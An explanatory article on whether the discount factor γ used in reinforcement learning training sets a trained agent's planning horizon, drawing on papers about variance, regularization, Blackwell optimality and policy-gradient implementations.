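# Whether the training discount factor sets a learned agent's planning horizon

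## What the discount factor is and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, or agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number it receives after each action. Because many actions bring reward only later, whoever sets up the training has to decide how much a late reward counts against an early one. They usually do this with the discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. Engineers often choose γ to keep training stable (a lower value reduces the variance of the learning signal), without any view about how much the future matters. The question is whether the trained agent's own choices between sooner and later rewards follow the γ used in training, and how closely. This matters partly for safety, because an agent that gives the distant future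 no weight has little reason to gather resources for it.

### Return, episode and discounting

In a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, the agent is the program that steers the robot. Once a second, the agent receives an observation (bumper contacts, a map, the battery level) and picks an action. Its reward is the amount of dirt the robot has just sucked up. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on observations, and learning means changing that rule. An episode is one bounded run of the task. The robot leaves its dock and cleans until the battery is flat. Somebody then carries it back and scatters new dirt, and the next run starts afresh.

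Learning pushes up the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, each weighted by its delay:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. If γ = 0, only that next reward counts, and researchers call the training myopic. If γ = 1, every reward in the episode counts equally.

Suppose the battery has charge for one more job. The robot can collect one unit of nearby dirt on the next step, or two units from a rug ten steps after that. The nearby dirt gives a return of 1 and the rug gives 2γ¹⁰, which is 0.70 at γ = 0.9 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99. The rug is the better choice when γ is above about 0.933.

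The end of the episode also limits which rewards count, separately from the discount factor. Even at γ = 1, dirt that settles on the floor tomorrow adds nothing to any return in today's run. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) describes the traditional arrangement as γ = 1 for episodic tasks and γ < 1 for tasks that go on indefinitely, where an undiscounted sum could grow without limit.

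### How far a discount factor reaches

Economists often quote a discount rate instead. It is 1/γ − 1, the extra fraction a reward would need to make up for one step's delay. A patient agent therefore has a high discount factor and a low discount rate. The names are easy to confuse because many computer scientists call γ itself the discount rate, including Naik, Shariff and colleagues in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019).

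The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the discount horizon, which many papers call the effective horizon, and it is the usual rule of thumb for how many steps ahead a discount factor reaches. At γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, and *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes an agent with that setting as taking approximately 100 future steps into account. This simplifies a little, because the weights shrink gradually, with no cutoff at step 100. A reward 100 steps away still has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and about 37% of the total weight lies beyond that.

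Two other measures are the half-life and the ε-effective horizon. The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts for half. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the ε-effective horizon as the delay after which no more than a fraction ε of the total weight remains. For a constant γ, it equals log_γ ε, rounded up. He proves that, with rewards and values scaled between 0 and 1, ignoring everything beyond that delay changes the value of any policy by at most ε. The last column below uses ε = 1%.

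| γ | Discount rate per step | Discount horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Delay after which 1% of the weight remains (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 | about 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 100 | about 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 1,000 | about 693 | 4,603 |

For any given γ, the longest of these measures is six or seven times the shortest, so a quoted horizon is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

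The discount factor γ also means little without the length of a step. A step may be one frame of a video game, one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's output, or a whole turn in a conversation. At 60 frames a second, the 100 steps of γ = 0.99 last less than two seconds. For a program that restocks a warehouse once a day, they last more than three months. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, a paper on engine control, sets 1/(1−γ) equal to the physical duration that matters divided by the length of a step. If the controller then acts twice as often, γ has to rise from 0.99 to 0.995 to cover the same duration.

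### A preference or a setting

Economists and engineers use nearly the same discounting formula but interpret it differently. In economics, as Rawat explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026), the agent is a human decision-maker or a social planner, and the discount factor describes how much less the agent values an outcome because it comes later, which is called time preference. Rawat traces the standard form to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived constant discounting from the conditions that preferences depend on the gap between two dates, not the dates themselves, and that people prefer to have good things sooner.

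In reinforcement learning the agent is an algorithm, and γ serves purposes unrelated to anyone's preferences. It keeps an infinite sum of rewards finite and, at least in the textbook setting, guarantees that repeated updates of the value estimates converge on a single answer. Rawat observes that engineers therefore often treat it as a tuning parameter. Pitis adds that nobody has established fixed discounting as a model of human preferences in general. He constructs a set of preferences over walks along a cliff, each of which seems reasonable, that no fixed γ can reproduce in a simple three-state model.

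The two readings still overlap. Leike introduces discounting because an infinite sum of rewards may diverge, and he avoids this technical problem by letting the agent "prioritize the present over the future". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) lists both purposes, bounded sums and an incentive to finish quickly. Sometimes the incentive is part of the task. In a navigation problem whose only reward is +1 at the goal, an agent gains nothing by hurrying unless rewards are discounted, in which case every wasted step slightly lowers its return. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which gives this example, holds that γ should ideally come from the task. But it concedes that a lower γ makes training much more stable when the agent is a neural network, even if the objective includes no discounting.

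Once somebody has lowered γ for that reason, it no longer reflects what anyone wants, so we need to distinguish two discount factors. The learning algorithm uses the training discount. The designer would judge the finished agent using the evaluation discount, which expresses how much the designer cares about later outcomes.

Naik and colleagues show that the choice of algorithm can determine which reading fits. In a task that never ends, averaging a policy's discounted value over the states it visits, weighted by how often it visits them, gives the average reward per step times a constant. The same policy is therefore best at every γ, and γ is only "a hyper-parameter of the algorithm", an engineer's setting. Common algorithms such as Q-learning instead estimate the discounted value of each action in the current state and mostly take the action with the highest value. For these algorithms,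 γ changes the problem the agent is solving. For example, if such an agent can get +1 immediately by going left or +2 after five steps by going right, it goes left if γ is low and right if γ is high.

### Three things that "planning horizon" runs together

Papers often use "planning horizon" to mean how far into the future γ gives rewards significant weight, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* does. The phrase covers three things that can differ. The first is the weight that the training objective gives the future, which γ and the episode length together determine. The second is the time preference on which the trained agent acts. The third is lookahead depth, the number of steps ahead that an agent computes, or would need to compute, to choose its action.

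An agent can be patient but unable to plan. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might give the dirt on the rug almost its full weight but be unable to work out a route round the sofa to reach it. It would take the nearby dirt instead and seem short-sighted to an onlooker. A vacuum cleaner that plans well could make the same choice because it is impatient. It would work out the route and correctly predict the two units of dirt on the rug, but discount them so heavily that it takes the one unit available now.

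Board games provide real examples of pursuing a distant goal with shallow lookahead. Claude Shannon's 1950 design for a chess program, which Rawat recounts, searches a limited number of moves ahead and then scores the position with a formula. The reward comes only at the end of the game, perhaps dozens of moves later, and the formula substitutes for searching the rest of the game. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned such a formula. After training on 173,989 moves from books of expert play, it ranked the book's move first or second 64% of the time without lookahead, and it did better with lookahead. A policy can thus serve a distant goal without computing distant consequences at the moment of choice, because training has already taken them into account.

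Time preference is harder to determine than the other two because nobody can read it directly from a trained network. An observer can instead look for the discount factor, or range of factors, that would account for the agent's choices. This is the agent's revealed discount, and it is often a wide range. For example, a robot's choice to cross to the rug shows only that its γ would have to exceed about 0.933.

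The range can even split into two separate pieces. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 at once and the right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50. The right branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only for γ between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. It is worth 4.5 both at γ = 0.1, where the 50 is heavily discounted, and at γ = 0.9, where the later loss nearly cancels the 50. The agent goes left in both cases, so nobody could tell from this choice alone which of the two discount factors it has.

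An agent's choices may also not fit any single γ. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) considers a choice between $1 at some date and $1.10 one step later. Whatever the date, an agent with a constant discount factor waits if γ is above about 0.91 and otherwise takes the dollar. People and animals sometimes reverse such preferences as the date comes closer, and a trained agent might too.

### Why an agent might inherit γ, and why it might not

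On the simple view, training rewards a policy for maximising discounted return, so the trained policy trades immediate against future reward at the rate γ sets. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) states that γ "determines an agent's preference for immediate versus future rewards". Its example is a program that manages treatment for type 2 diabetes. A patient may want aggressive short-term control of blood sugar before an important event and more conservative treatment at other times. The paper proposes letting users adjust γ to shift the program's behaviour, which is useful only if the behaviour does follow γ.

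There are several reasons to doubt that γ sets a trained agent's planning horizon. Training may end with a policy far from the best one for its γ. Different values of γ can favour the same behaviour, as at the fork, in which case training does not determine the agent's time preference. γ is part of the learning rule, and the trained policy usually runs with frozen parameters and no explicit γ in its calculations. The agent may have learned a goal that was only correlated with reward during training, and that goal could have its own time horizon, perhaps extending beyond the end of an episode. Finally, a language model has learned from a great deal of human writing about the present and the future before its reinforcement learning begins.

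Settling all of this takes more than one kind of evidence. Theorems can establish how tightly γ constrains the best policy in a given class of tasks, but they often assume that learning succeeds. Experiments with small agents don't need that assumption, and a researcher who controls the whole environment can change γ, hold everything else fixed and watch what the agent does. A single clear case of an agent that trains at γ = 0 and still gives up immediate reward for later reward would refute the simple view as a general rule, but it wouldn't show how common such cases are.

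Tests on tasks longer than those in training measure horizon generalization, which is success on long tasks that follows from learning on short ones. These tests are mainly evidence of ability. An agent that completes a task ten times longer than any in its training can keep going for that long, but this does not establish how it would trade a reward now against one at the end of the task. An agent that fails may still value distant rewards but not know how to reach them.

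Training runs with language-model agents could show whether findings from toy environments carry over to deployed systems, although the models' earlier training on text makes it harder to attribute any result to γ. In choice tests, a model chooses between something smaller soon and something larger later, and its answers yield a revealed discount if they are consistent enough. These tests don't establish where the preference came from or whether the model would act on it during a real task. Arguments about goals that outlast training episodes concern outcomes that fall outside every return computed in training. They can make such goals credible, but only experiments can measure how often they arise.

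## Why engineers train with a lower discount factor than they want

Researchers who train agents on Atari video games usually judge the finished agent by its total score, which means evaluating it with a discount factor of 1. Yet they typically train it with a smaller γ, as Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) point out in *POMRL*. Researchers do this because an agent learning from limited, noisy experience often reaches a higher total score when training gives distant rewards less weight. The practice is common but not universal (language-model training often keeps γ = 1), so the training γ may not show how much engineers value distant rewards.

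### Noise from distant rewards

Suppose that every reward carries independent random noise with variance σ². Discounting multiplies a reward k steps later by γᵏ and its variance by γ²ᵏ. The variance of the whole return is therefore

σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1 − γ²).

The last column below gives the number of runs an agent would need to estimate the average return with a standard error of 0.1σ.

| γ | Discount horizon (steps) | Variance of the return | Standard deviation | Runs needed |
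| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.3σ² | 2.3σ | about 530 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50σ² | 7.1σ | about 5,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500σ² | 22σ | about 50,000 |

A horizon ten times as long therefore needs about ten times as much data for the same precision. In practice it can need even more, because noise is rarely independent from one step to the next. If a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck on a cable for a hundred steps, that one accident affects a hundred rewards.

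Whether a lower γ helps depends on how long an action's effects last. Suppose one action collects an extra unit of dirt on the next step and changes nothing afterwards. Its advantage over the alternative is one unit at every γ, but the noise around that unit triples as γ goes from 0.9 to 0.99, so the better action is easier to detect at the lower value. Now suppose the action clears a blocked brush and adds one unit to every later reward. Its advantage is 1/(1−γ), which rises from 10 to 100 while the noise only triples, so the higher γ makes the better action easier to detect.

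*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) builds this trade-off into a method for training neural-network policies. The method makes an action more likely if it did better than the policy's usual behaviour in the same situation, and that difference is called the action's advantage. The goal is to maximise total undiscounted reward, and the paper uses γ only as a "variance reduction parameter in an undiscounted problem".

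To work out what γ costs, they split the advantage by delay. For each delay l, they take the reward expected l steps after the action and subtract the reward expected at that time if one knows only the starting situation. Adding up these differences with weights γˡ gives the discounted advantage. Lowering γ in effect drops the differences at delays well beyond 1/(1−γ), which does little harm if the action's influence has died out by then. If it hasn't, the estimate is biased, and more data won't remove the bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance, because a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples. (Their update also differs from the exact gradient of the discounted return, which is a separate complication.)

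Their method has a second parameter, λ. Lowering it also reduces noise, because the method then relies more on the agent's own estimates of future value and less on the rewards that happened to follow. Lowering λ introduces bias only when those estimates are wrong, whereas lowering γ introduces bias even when they are perfect. In the experiments, the best λ was much lower than the best γ, and Schulman and colleagues think this difference in bias is probably why.

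"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" tests its method on a cart that balances a pole for up to 1,000 steps. The best results came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99, which are discount horizons of 25 to 100 steps. The paper also trains a simulated two-legged robot to run in episodes of up to 2,000 steps of 0.01 seconds each, or 20 seconds. The best γ was between 0.99 and 0.995, a discount horizon of only one or two seconds. After 1,000 rounds of training, the robot had a fast gait that the paper describes as effectively completely stable.

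A short horizon is probably enough for running. A bad step usually leads to a fall within a second or two, so a robot that always avoids falling in the next two seconds will stay up for the whole episode. Maximising total reward then produces much the same gait as maximising heavily discounted reward, so the robot's success over 20 seconds doesn't show that it plans 20 seconds ahead.

### Overfitting to a small sample

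A long horizon can also mislead an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has gone through a certain door twice and found a very dusty room both times. It may conclude that the door always leads to a lot of dirt and plan its whole route around reaching that room. With a low γ, dirt in a distant room adds little to a route's estimated value, so the error affects the plan less.

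*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) analyses this problem for an agent that estimates from data how often each action leads from one state to another. The agent then computes the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact, using a training discount γ (their "guidance discount factor") that may be lower than the evaluation discount, γₑ. The planning loss is the value the agent gives up by using this policy instead of the truly best one. Jiang and colleagues measure it in the real environment, with γₑ, from the starting state where the gap is largest.

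If the agent knows the rewards and has n samples of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ

planning loss ≤ Rmax · (γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax / (1 − γ)²] · √[log(2·S·A·Π/δ) / 2n].

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor. It falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ and does not depend on the amount of data. The second term is the loss from errors in the model, which grows with γ and shrinks as n increases. With little data, the sum can be smallest at a γ well below γₑ. The best training discount factor rises as data accumulates.

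The new element in this bound is Π, which Jiang and colleagues get by fixing the rewards and counting the policies that could be optimal for some choice of where actions lead. At γ = 0, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state qualifies (barring ties), because where an action leads makes no difference.

Raising γ never removes a policy from the list of those that are best in some world. For example, if a policy is best in one world at γ = 0.9, it is also best at γ = 0.99 in a slower version of that world, where the state stays the same with probability 0.91 on each step. The longer discount horizon makes up for the longer waits.

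At a high enough γ, almost any policy is optimal in some world. Given a policy, we can construct a world where its actions lead to the best state forever and all other actions lead to a worse state forever. When γ is high enough, this permanent difference outweighs any immediate reward. The construction fixes the policy's action in two of the states and leaves the rest free, so with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal.

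A short list of candidate policies protects the agent because chance patterns in the data are less likely to make a bad policy look best when there are fewer candidates. A statistician with five data points fits a straight line rather than an elaborate curve for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues tested randomly generated tasks with γₑ = 0.99 and 2 to 20 samples of each action in each state. As expected, the chosen policy did steadily better in the estimated model as γ rose, but in the real environment it did best at an intermediate γ, which increased with the number of samples.

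Jiang and colleagues left open whether the list of policies grows smoothly with γ or jumps at some point. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated the list's length for tasks with 10 states and 2 actions. For a fixed set of rewards, they generated random worlds until 5,000 in a row produced no new optimal policy. The list grew gradually with γ. Their fitted formula, 11e^γ − 10, gives 1 policy at γ = 0 and about 20 at γ = 0.99. This is far below 256, presumably because random generation rarely produces worlds like the ones built for the proof.

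Their calculations also show how loose the bound is. With γₑ = 0.99, the bound puts the best γ at 0 whenever n is below 50,000 and at 0.99, meaning no reduction, once n exceeds 900,000. But when Arumugam and colleagues simulated the tasks, using data sets of only 5 to 50 runs of ten steps each, intermediate values of γ did best. The bound explains why the best γ rises with the amount of data, but an engineer couldn't use it to choose a value.

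Arumugam and colleagues then obtained a very similar benefit without lowering γ, by having the agent plan as if it would act at random some fraction ε of the time. This makes it harder to tailor a policy to quirks of the model. An intermediate ε worked best, and the best value fell as the amount of data grew. The plot of results against ε was almost a mirror image of the plot against γ. Random actions have no obvious connection to time preference, so protection against model error explains the benefit of a low γ in these tasks better than any merit in impatience does.

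### Two descriptions of the same training run

In machine learning, regularization is any restriction or penalty that stops a model from fitting noise. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) prove that lowering γ in temporal-difference learning, a family of algorithms, is exactly equivalent to adding such a penalty. After each step, these algorithms move their estimate of the current state's value, V(s), towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state.

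Running this algorithm at a γ below γₑ produces exactly the same sequence of parameters as running it at γₑ with three changes: adding the penalty λV(s)², multiplying the rewards by γₑ/γ, and multiplying the learning rate by γ/γₑ. Here λ = (γₑ − γ)/2γ. For γ = 0.9 and γₑ = 0.99, λ is 0.05, the rewards go up by 10% and the learning rate goes down by about 9%.

The first engineer's update is proportional to r + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying this by γₑ/γ gives (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − (γₑ/γ)V(s), and the lower learning rate cancels the multiplication. The result is the ordinary update at γₑ with larger rewards, except that V(s) has slightly too much weight. This excess equals the slope of the penalty.

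One engineer would say that the algorithm looks about 10 steps ahead, and the other that it looks about 100 steps ahead and penalizes large value estimates. Both descriptions are correct. The two settings produce identical final parameters, so nobody could tell from the trained network which one was used.

Amit and colleagues also found that a lower γ substantially improved value estimates on 4 × 4 grids with randomly generated rewards and movements when data was scarce. L2 regularization, a standard penalty on parameter size, improved them by a similar amount. Both helped more when the data covered the states evenly. They also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment, because a short sample then represents the whole poorly.

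Amit and colleagues then tested simulated robots, giving each agent at most 200,000 steps of experience and scoring it on undiscounted reward, which gives late rewards full weight. At 200,000 steps, values of γ around 0.99 did best. With less experience, lower values were generally better. For Ant, a four-legged robot, they cite γ = 0.8, a discount horizon of only five steps. Results varied considerably between robots, and they recommend searching for the best γ separately for each environment and amount of data.

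*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) questions the usual explanation that a lower γ works by ignoring delayed effects. It proves that planning with a lower γ gives the same best policy as planning with the full γₑ in an altered model, where each step has probability ε = (γₑ − γ)/γₑ of drawing the next state at random from a fixed distribution, regardless of the agent's current state or action. The draw has the same expected value for every action, so it doesn't favor any of them. It only reduces how much the agent's choices influence what comes later. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to a random draw on about 9% of steps.

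An agent with γ = 0.9, as before, values the two units on the rug at 0.70 and takes the one unit nearby. An agent with γ = 0.99 that expects the lottery on 9% of steps puts its chance of getting through ten steps without one at about 39%, so it values the rug at 2 × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.39, which is also 0.70. The lottery itself adds the same amount to both options, so this agent takes the nearby unit too. It does so because it thinks it probably won't reach the rug, whereas the first agent does so because it discounts later rewards more heavily.

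The theorem also exposes a flaw in the method. Statisticians often regularize an estimate by mixing imaginary observations with the real ones. They normally fix the number of imaginary observations in advance, so these matter less as real data comes in. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. A door the robot has tried 10 times gets one imaginary observation, and a door it has tried 1,000 times gets 100. A lower γ regularizes well-explored actions more strongly in the sense that it adds more imaginary observations to them. The correction is 9% for both doors, although the robot knows far more about the second and needs much less correction there. Amit and colleagues noticed something similar in temporal-difference learning, where their penalty has less force in states the agent rarely visits and none in states it never visits.

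According to Rathnam and colleagues, lowering γ leads to poor performance when some actions have much more data than others. Adding a fixed number of imaginary observations for every action worked better across the environments they simulated. The problem matters outside simulations too because, they say, practitioners in mobile health, medicine and education commonly plan with a reduced γ or with γ = 0.

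The theorem undercuts the assumption that a low γ must mean that the agent cares little about the future, but it doesn't make such an agent more patient in practice. The two descriptions give the same policy, so both agents leave the rug alone, and an onlooker would infer the same revealed discount from their choices. At γ = 0 the distinction between the descriptions disappears, because the lottery then decides every step and the agent has no influence on the future.

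### Partial observability and rising schedules

Robots and software agents often can't observe everything that matters. A vacuum cleaner with only bump sensors, for example, can't tell two identical corridors apart. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue that this limited observation strengthens the case for a short horizon.

Like Jiang and colleagues, they divide the planning loss into a part caused by the shorter horizon and a part caused by the inaccurate model, but they judge policies at the Blackwell discount factor. This is the threshold above which raising γ no longer changes the best policy, and every task with finitely many states and actions has one. Their bound depends on how much the value of the best policy differs from state to state and how much the choice of action changes where the agent goes next.

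An agent loses nothing by training at γ = 0 if its actions don't influence what comes next. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system in which today's recommendation doesn't affect how well tomorrow's will do. Many real applications already use γ = 0 because data is scarce, and this is harmless when they meet that condition.

For partial observability, Lefebvre and Durand redefine both features using summaries of the agent's observations so far. The rough intuition is that the robot has to give two corridors that look identical the same value, somewhere between their true values, so the differences that a long horizon could exploit look smaller. They say only that a shorter horizon *might* help, and some tasks will be exceptions. For example, a robot that could identify its corridor by first making a detour to a landmark would need a fairly high γ for the detour to seem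 worthwhile.

Better knowledge of the environment raises the best γ. Khetarpal and colleagues study an agent that faces a series of related tasks and carries over what it has learned about the environment. In a simulated task with 10 states, they held the number of new samples fixed and gave the agent's model increasingly accurate prior knowledge. The best γ rose and the planning loss fell. They therefore propose increasing γ slowly as the agent works through the series.

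Amit and colleagues trace the idea of raising γ during training to Prokhorov and Wunsch in 1997. They add that OpenAI used a similar schedule for OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2. People who raise γ partway through a run usually do so because they expect the agent to make better use of distant rewards once it has learned more, not because they have come to value those rewards more.

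### What γ records

A training discount factor thus often reflects limits of the data, such as noisy rewards, limited experience, or an agent's partial view of its environment. Designers who treat it as a measure of the agent's patience may overestimate or underestimate that patience.

Anyone who infers an agent's planning horizon from its training discount factor may underestimate how far ahead its behaviour reaches. Schulman and colleagues' robot trained with a horizon of one or two seconds and ran stably in episodes of up to 20 seconds. If a task's Blackwell discount factor is 0.95, an agent that learns the best policy for γ = 0.95 has also learned the best policy for γ = 0.9999. It would be wrong to expect that agent to neglect anything more than about 20 steps away in that task.

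They may also overestimate it. Amit and colleagues' proof implies that, for a temporal-difference learner with γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.05·V(s)² has the same effect as lowering γ to 0.9 and rescaling the rewards. Rescaling doesn't change which option is better, so the learner ends up with the preferences of one with γ = 0.9. Its discount factor suggests a horizon of 100 steps, but it would choose the nearby dirt over the rug. Amit and colleagues report that a common recipe for simulated robots combines γ = 0.99 with an L2 penalty. That penalty applies to the network's weights and not directly to its value estimates, so the equivalence is only approximate and the size of the effect is hard to predict.

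Overestimating how much an agent cares about the distant future is less worrying for safety than underestimating it. Designers who underestimate it could rely on a short horizon that the agent's behaviour doesn't have.

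## What theory says about the link between discount factor and behaviour

In the simplest theoretical case, an agent knows its environment exactly and computes the best policy for its γ. Its behaviour then changes only in jumps as γ varies. At the fork in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, going left gives a reward of 10 at once, and going right gives 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is better only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72, so the agent goes left at every γ from 0 to 0.27 but has switched to going right by 0.29.

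In the paper's second fork, the left branch again yields a reward of 10. The values given for the right branch match a reward of 200 four steps later, which is worth 200γ⁴. The agent goes right once γ exceeds about 0.47, and raising γ further doesn't change its choice.

### Where the jumps stop

In any task with finitely many states and actions, the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into a finite number of intervals, and the best policy stays the same within each. This is because a fixed policy's discounted value is one polynomial in γ divided by another, so the value curves of two policies either coincide or cross at finitely many points. The agent never needs to choose at random, so it has only finitely many policies to compare. Two perfect optimizers with training discounts in the same interval therefore behave identically, barring ties.

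The last interval runs up to 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, if it is the best for every γ close enough to 1. Going left at the first fork is Blackwell optimal. It is also the best choice at γ = 0.1 but not at γ = 0.5, so a Blackwell-optimal policy can be best at one value of γ without being best at all higher values. It is always best above the Blackwell discount factor, a threshold that *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) introduced and that Lefebvre and Durand use. This threshold is about 0.72 for the first fork and 0.47 for the second.

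The threshold can be very close to 1. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and 1.001 on the next step needs γ above 0.999 to wait, and shrinking the difference between the rewards can bring the threshold as close to 1 as we like. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives its bounds under the assumption that rewards are whole numbers of limited size and probabilities have limited precision. It also cites tasks with chance events where the discount horizon at the threshold grows roughly as 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states, so thirty extra states would multiply the horizon by about a thousand.

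Those are worst cases built for proofs. In ordinary tasks, as Naik and colleagues explain, the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which an engineer usually doesn't know in advance. Engineers can't avoid the problem by setting γ very close to 1, because most algorithms that learn discounted values become increasingly unstable as γ approaches 1.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* gives a rough idea of how the useful horizon varies with the task. Its agents collected 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid and were scored on total reward. The best γ was 0.938 (a discount horizon of 16 steps) when the clusters were tight and 0.969 (32 steps) when the rewards were more spread out. These agents learned from experience, so the figures reflect both how far ahead the task requires an agent to look and how well the algorithm learns at each γ.

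### The weight that training code leaves out

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, doesn't compute exact optima. Many of its algorithms are actor-critic methods. The actor is the network that chooses actions, and the critic is a network that estimates how much discounted reward will follow. A typical update goes like this:

1. The agent runs for an episode, or part of one.
2. For each step t, the program estimates the discounted return from that step onwards, counting a reward k steps later at γᵏ.
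3. It changes the actor's parameters to make the action at step t more likely if that estimate is higher than the critic expected, and less likely if it is lower.
4. It adds up these changes over all steps.

If the aim is to maximise the discounted return from the start of the episode, the fourth step needs another factor. Everything that follows step t is already t steps away from the start, so the change for step t should carry the weight γᵗ. Write Q(sₜ, aₜ) for the expected discounted return after taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and ψₜ for the direction in which the parameters must move to make that action more likely. The correct update and the common one are, on average over episodes,

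correct: Σₜ γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ψₜ

common: Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) · ψₜ.

Both use γ inside Q. The common version drops only the outer γᵗ.

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight algorithms of this family in a popular software library, including PPO (proximal policy optimization), one of the most widely used. All eight leave out the explicit outer weight, and only one of the original papers mentions this.

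Omitting the outer weight has a practical benefit. At γ = 0.99, that weight falls to 0.7% by step 500, so a robot vacuum cleaner trained with it would learn very little about how to clean in the second half of a 1,000-step run. Its poor choices there would result from lack of training rather than impatience. Without the outer weight, the robot learns as much from step 900 as from step 1, and at both it learns to trade the next reward against later ones at the rate γ. In this respect, γ describes the agent's time preference better under the common code, because the same trade-off applies throughout the episode.

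The drawback is that training may no longer maximise any objective. Nota and Thomas show that the common update pushes up the discounted value of each state the agent visits, with weight 1 for the starting state and 1 − γ for each later visit. The update treats the frequency of those visits as fixed, although changing the policy changes where the agent goes. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) reaches the same conclusion.

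Their proof uses a task with two decisions, each controlled by one parameter. The agent first chooses whether to go on to a second state, and there it chooses whether to collect a reward of 1. If the update were the gradient of some function, the effect of the second parameter on the first one's update would have to equal the effect of the first parameter on the second one's update. In this task, the former is γ times the latter, so the update is not the gradient of any function when γ is below 1. The mismatch is only 1% at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0 the first parameter's update is zero.

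Nota and Thomas also construct a task where training at γ = 0 leads to the worst possible policy. The agent makes two decisions in a row, but it has a single parameter and must choose action A with the same probability both times. On the first step, A gives a reward of +1 and B gives −1. On the second, A gives −2 and leads to a later reward of +100, while B gives +2 and leads to −100. The total reward is 99 for always choosing A and −99 for always choosing B.

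With the outer weight, only the first reward of the episode would count at γ = 0, and training would favour A. Without it, the second step pushes towards B twice as hard as the first step pushes towards A, and the probability of B approaches one. This is the worst result both for total reward and for reward discounted from the start of the episode. We would still expect it of a myopic agent, since each decision responds only to its own immediate reward, and the choice affects that reward more at the second step. The example shows that the common update doesn't reliably maximise discounted return, but it doesn't refute the idea that training at a low γ makes an agent short-sighted.

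Nota and Thomas describe the limits of the proof. The common update can be a true gradient in some tasks, such as those with one-step episodes, and an update can improve an objective without being its gradient. Several of the eight algorithms add terms or reuse old data, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Nota and Thomas consider it an open question why methods that drop the weight work so well in practice.

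*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) alternatively interprets the common update as a biased approximation to maximising *undiscounted* reward. Schulman and colleagues had similarly used γ to reduce noise in a problem without discounting. On this interpretation, any impatience in the trained agent is an error in the approximation. The calculations are the same under either interpretation, so the dispute is about what designers intended and can't settle how the agent will behave.

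### What the missing weight changes in practice

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested the omission on simulated robots. They first scored agents on undiscounted reward and varied the critic's γ between 0.95 and 1. The best γ was always below 1. Noise explains part of this, but they suspected that long-horizon values are also harder for a network to represent.

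Lowering γ both shortens the critic's prediction problem and scales down the noise in its targets. To separate these effects, one experiment replaced the discounted critic with one that predicts the plain sum of the next H rewards. Shortening H shortens the prediction problem without scaling down the noise as γ does. Agents usually performed better with an intermediate H than with one covering the whole episode. This advantage largely disappeared when the network also had to learn predictions for all horizons up to 1,024 steps, which suggests that a shorter horizon had helped by allowing the network to use simpler internal features.

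They then scored agents on *discounted* return, for which the outer weight is mathematically correct. Standard PPO, which omits the weight, still beat the version that includes it in 8 of 12 combinations of robot and γ. Their explanation is that late steps resemble early ones, so training on late steps improves the features the network uses throughout.

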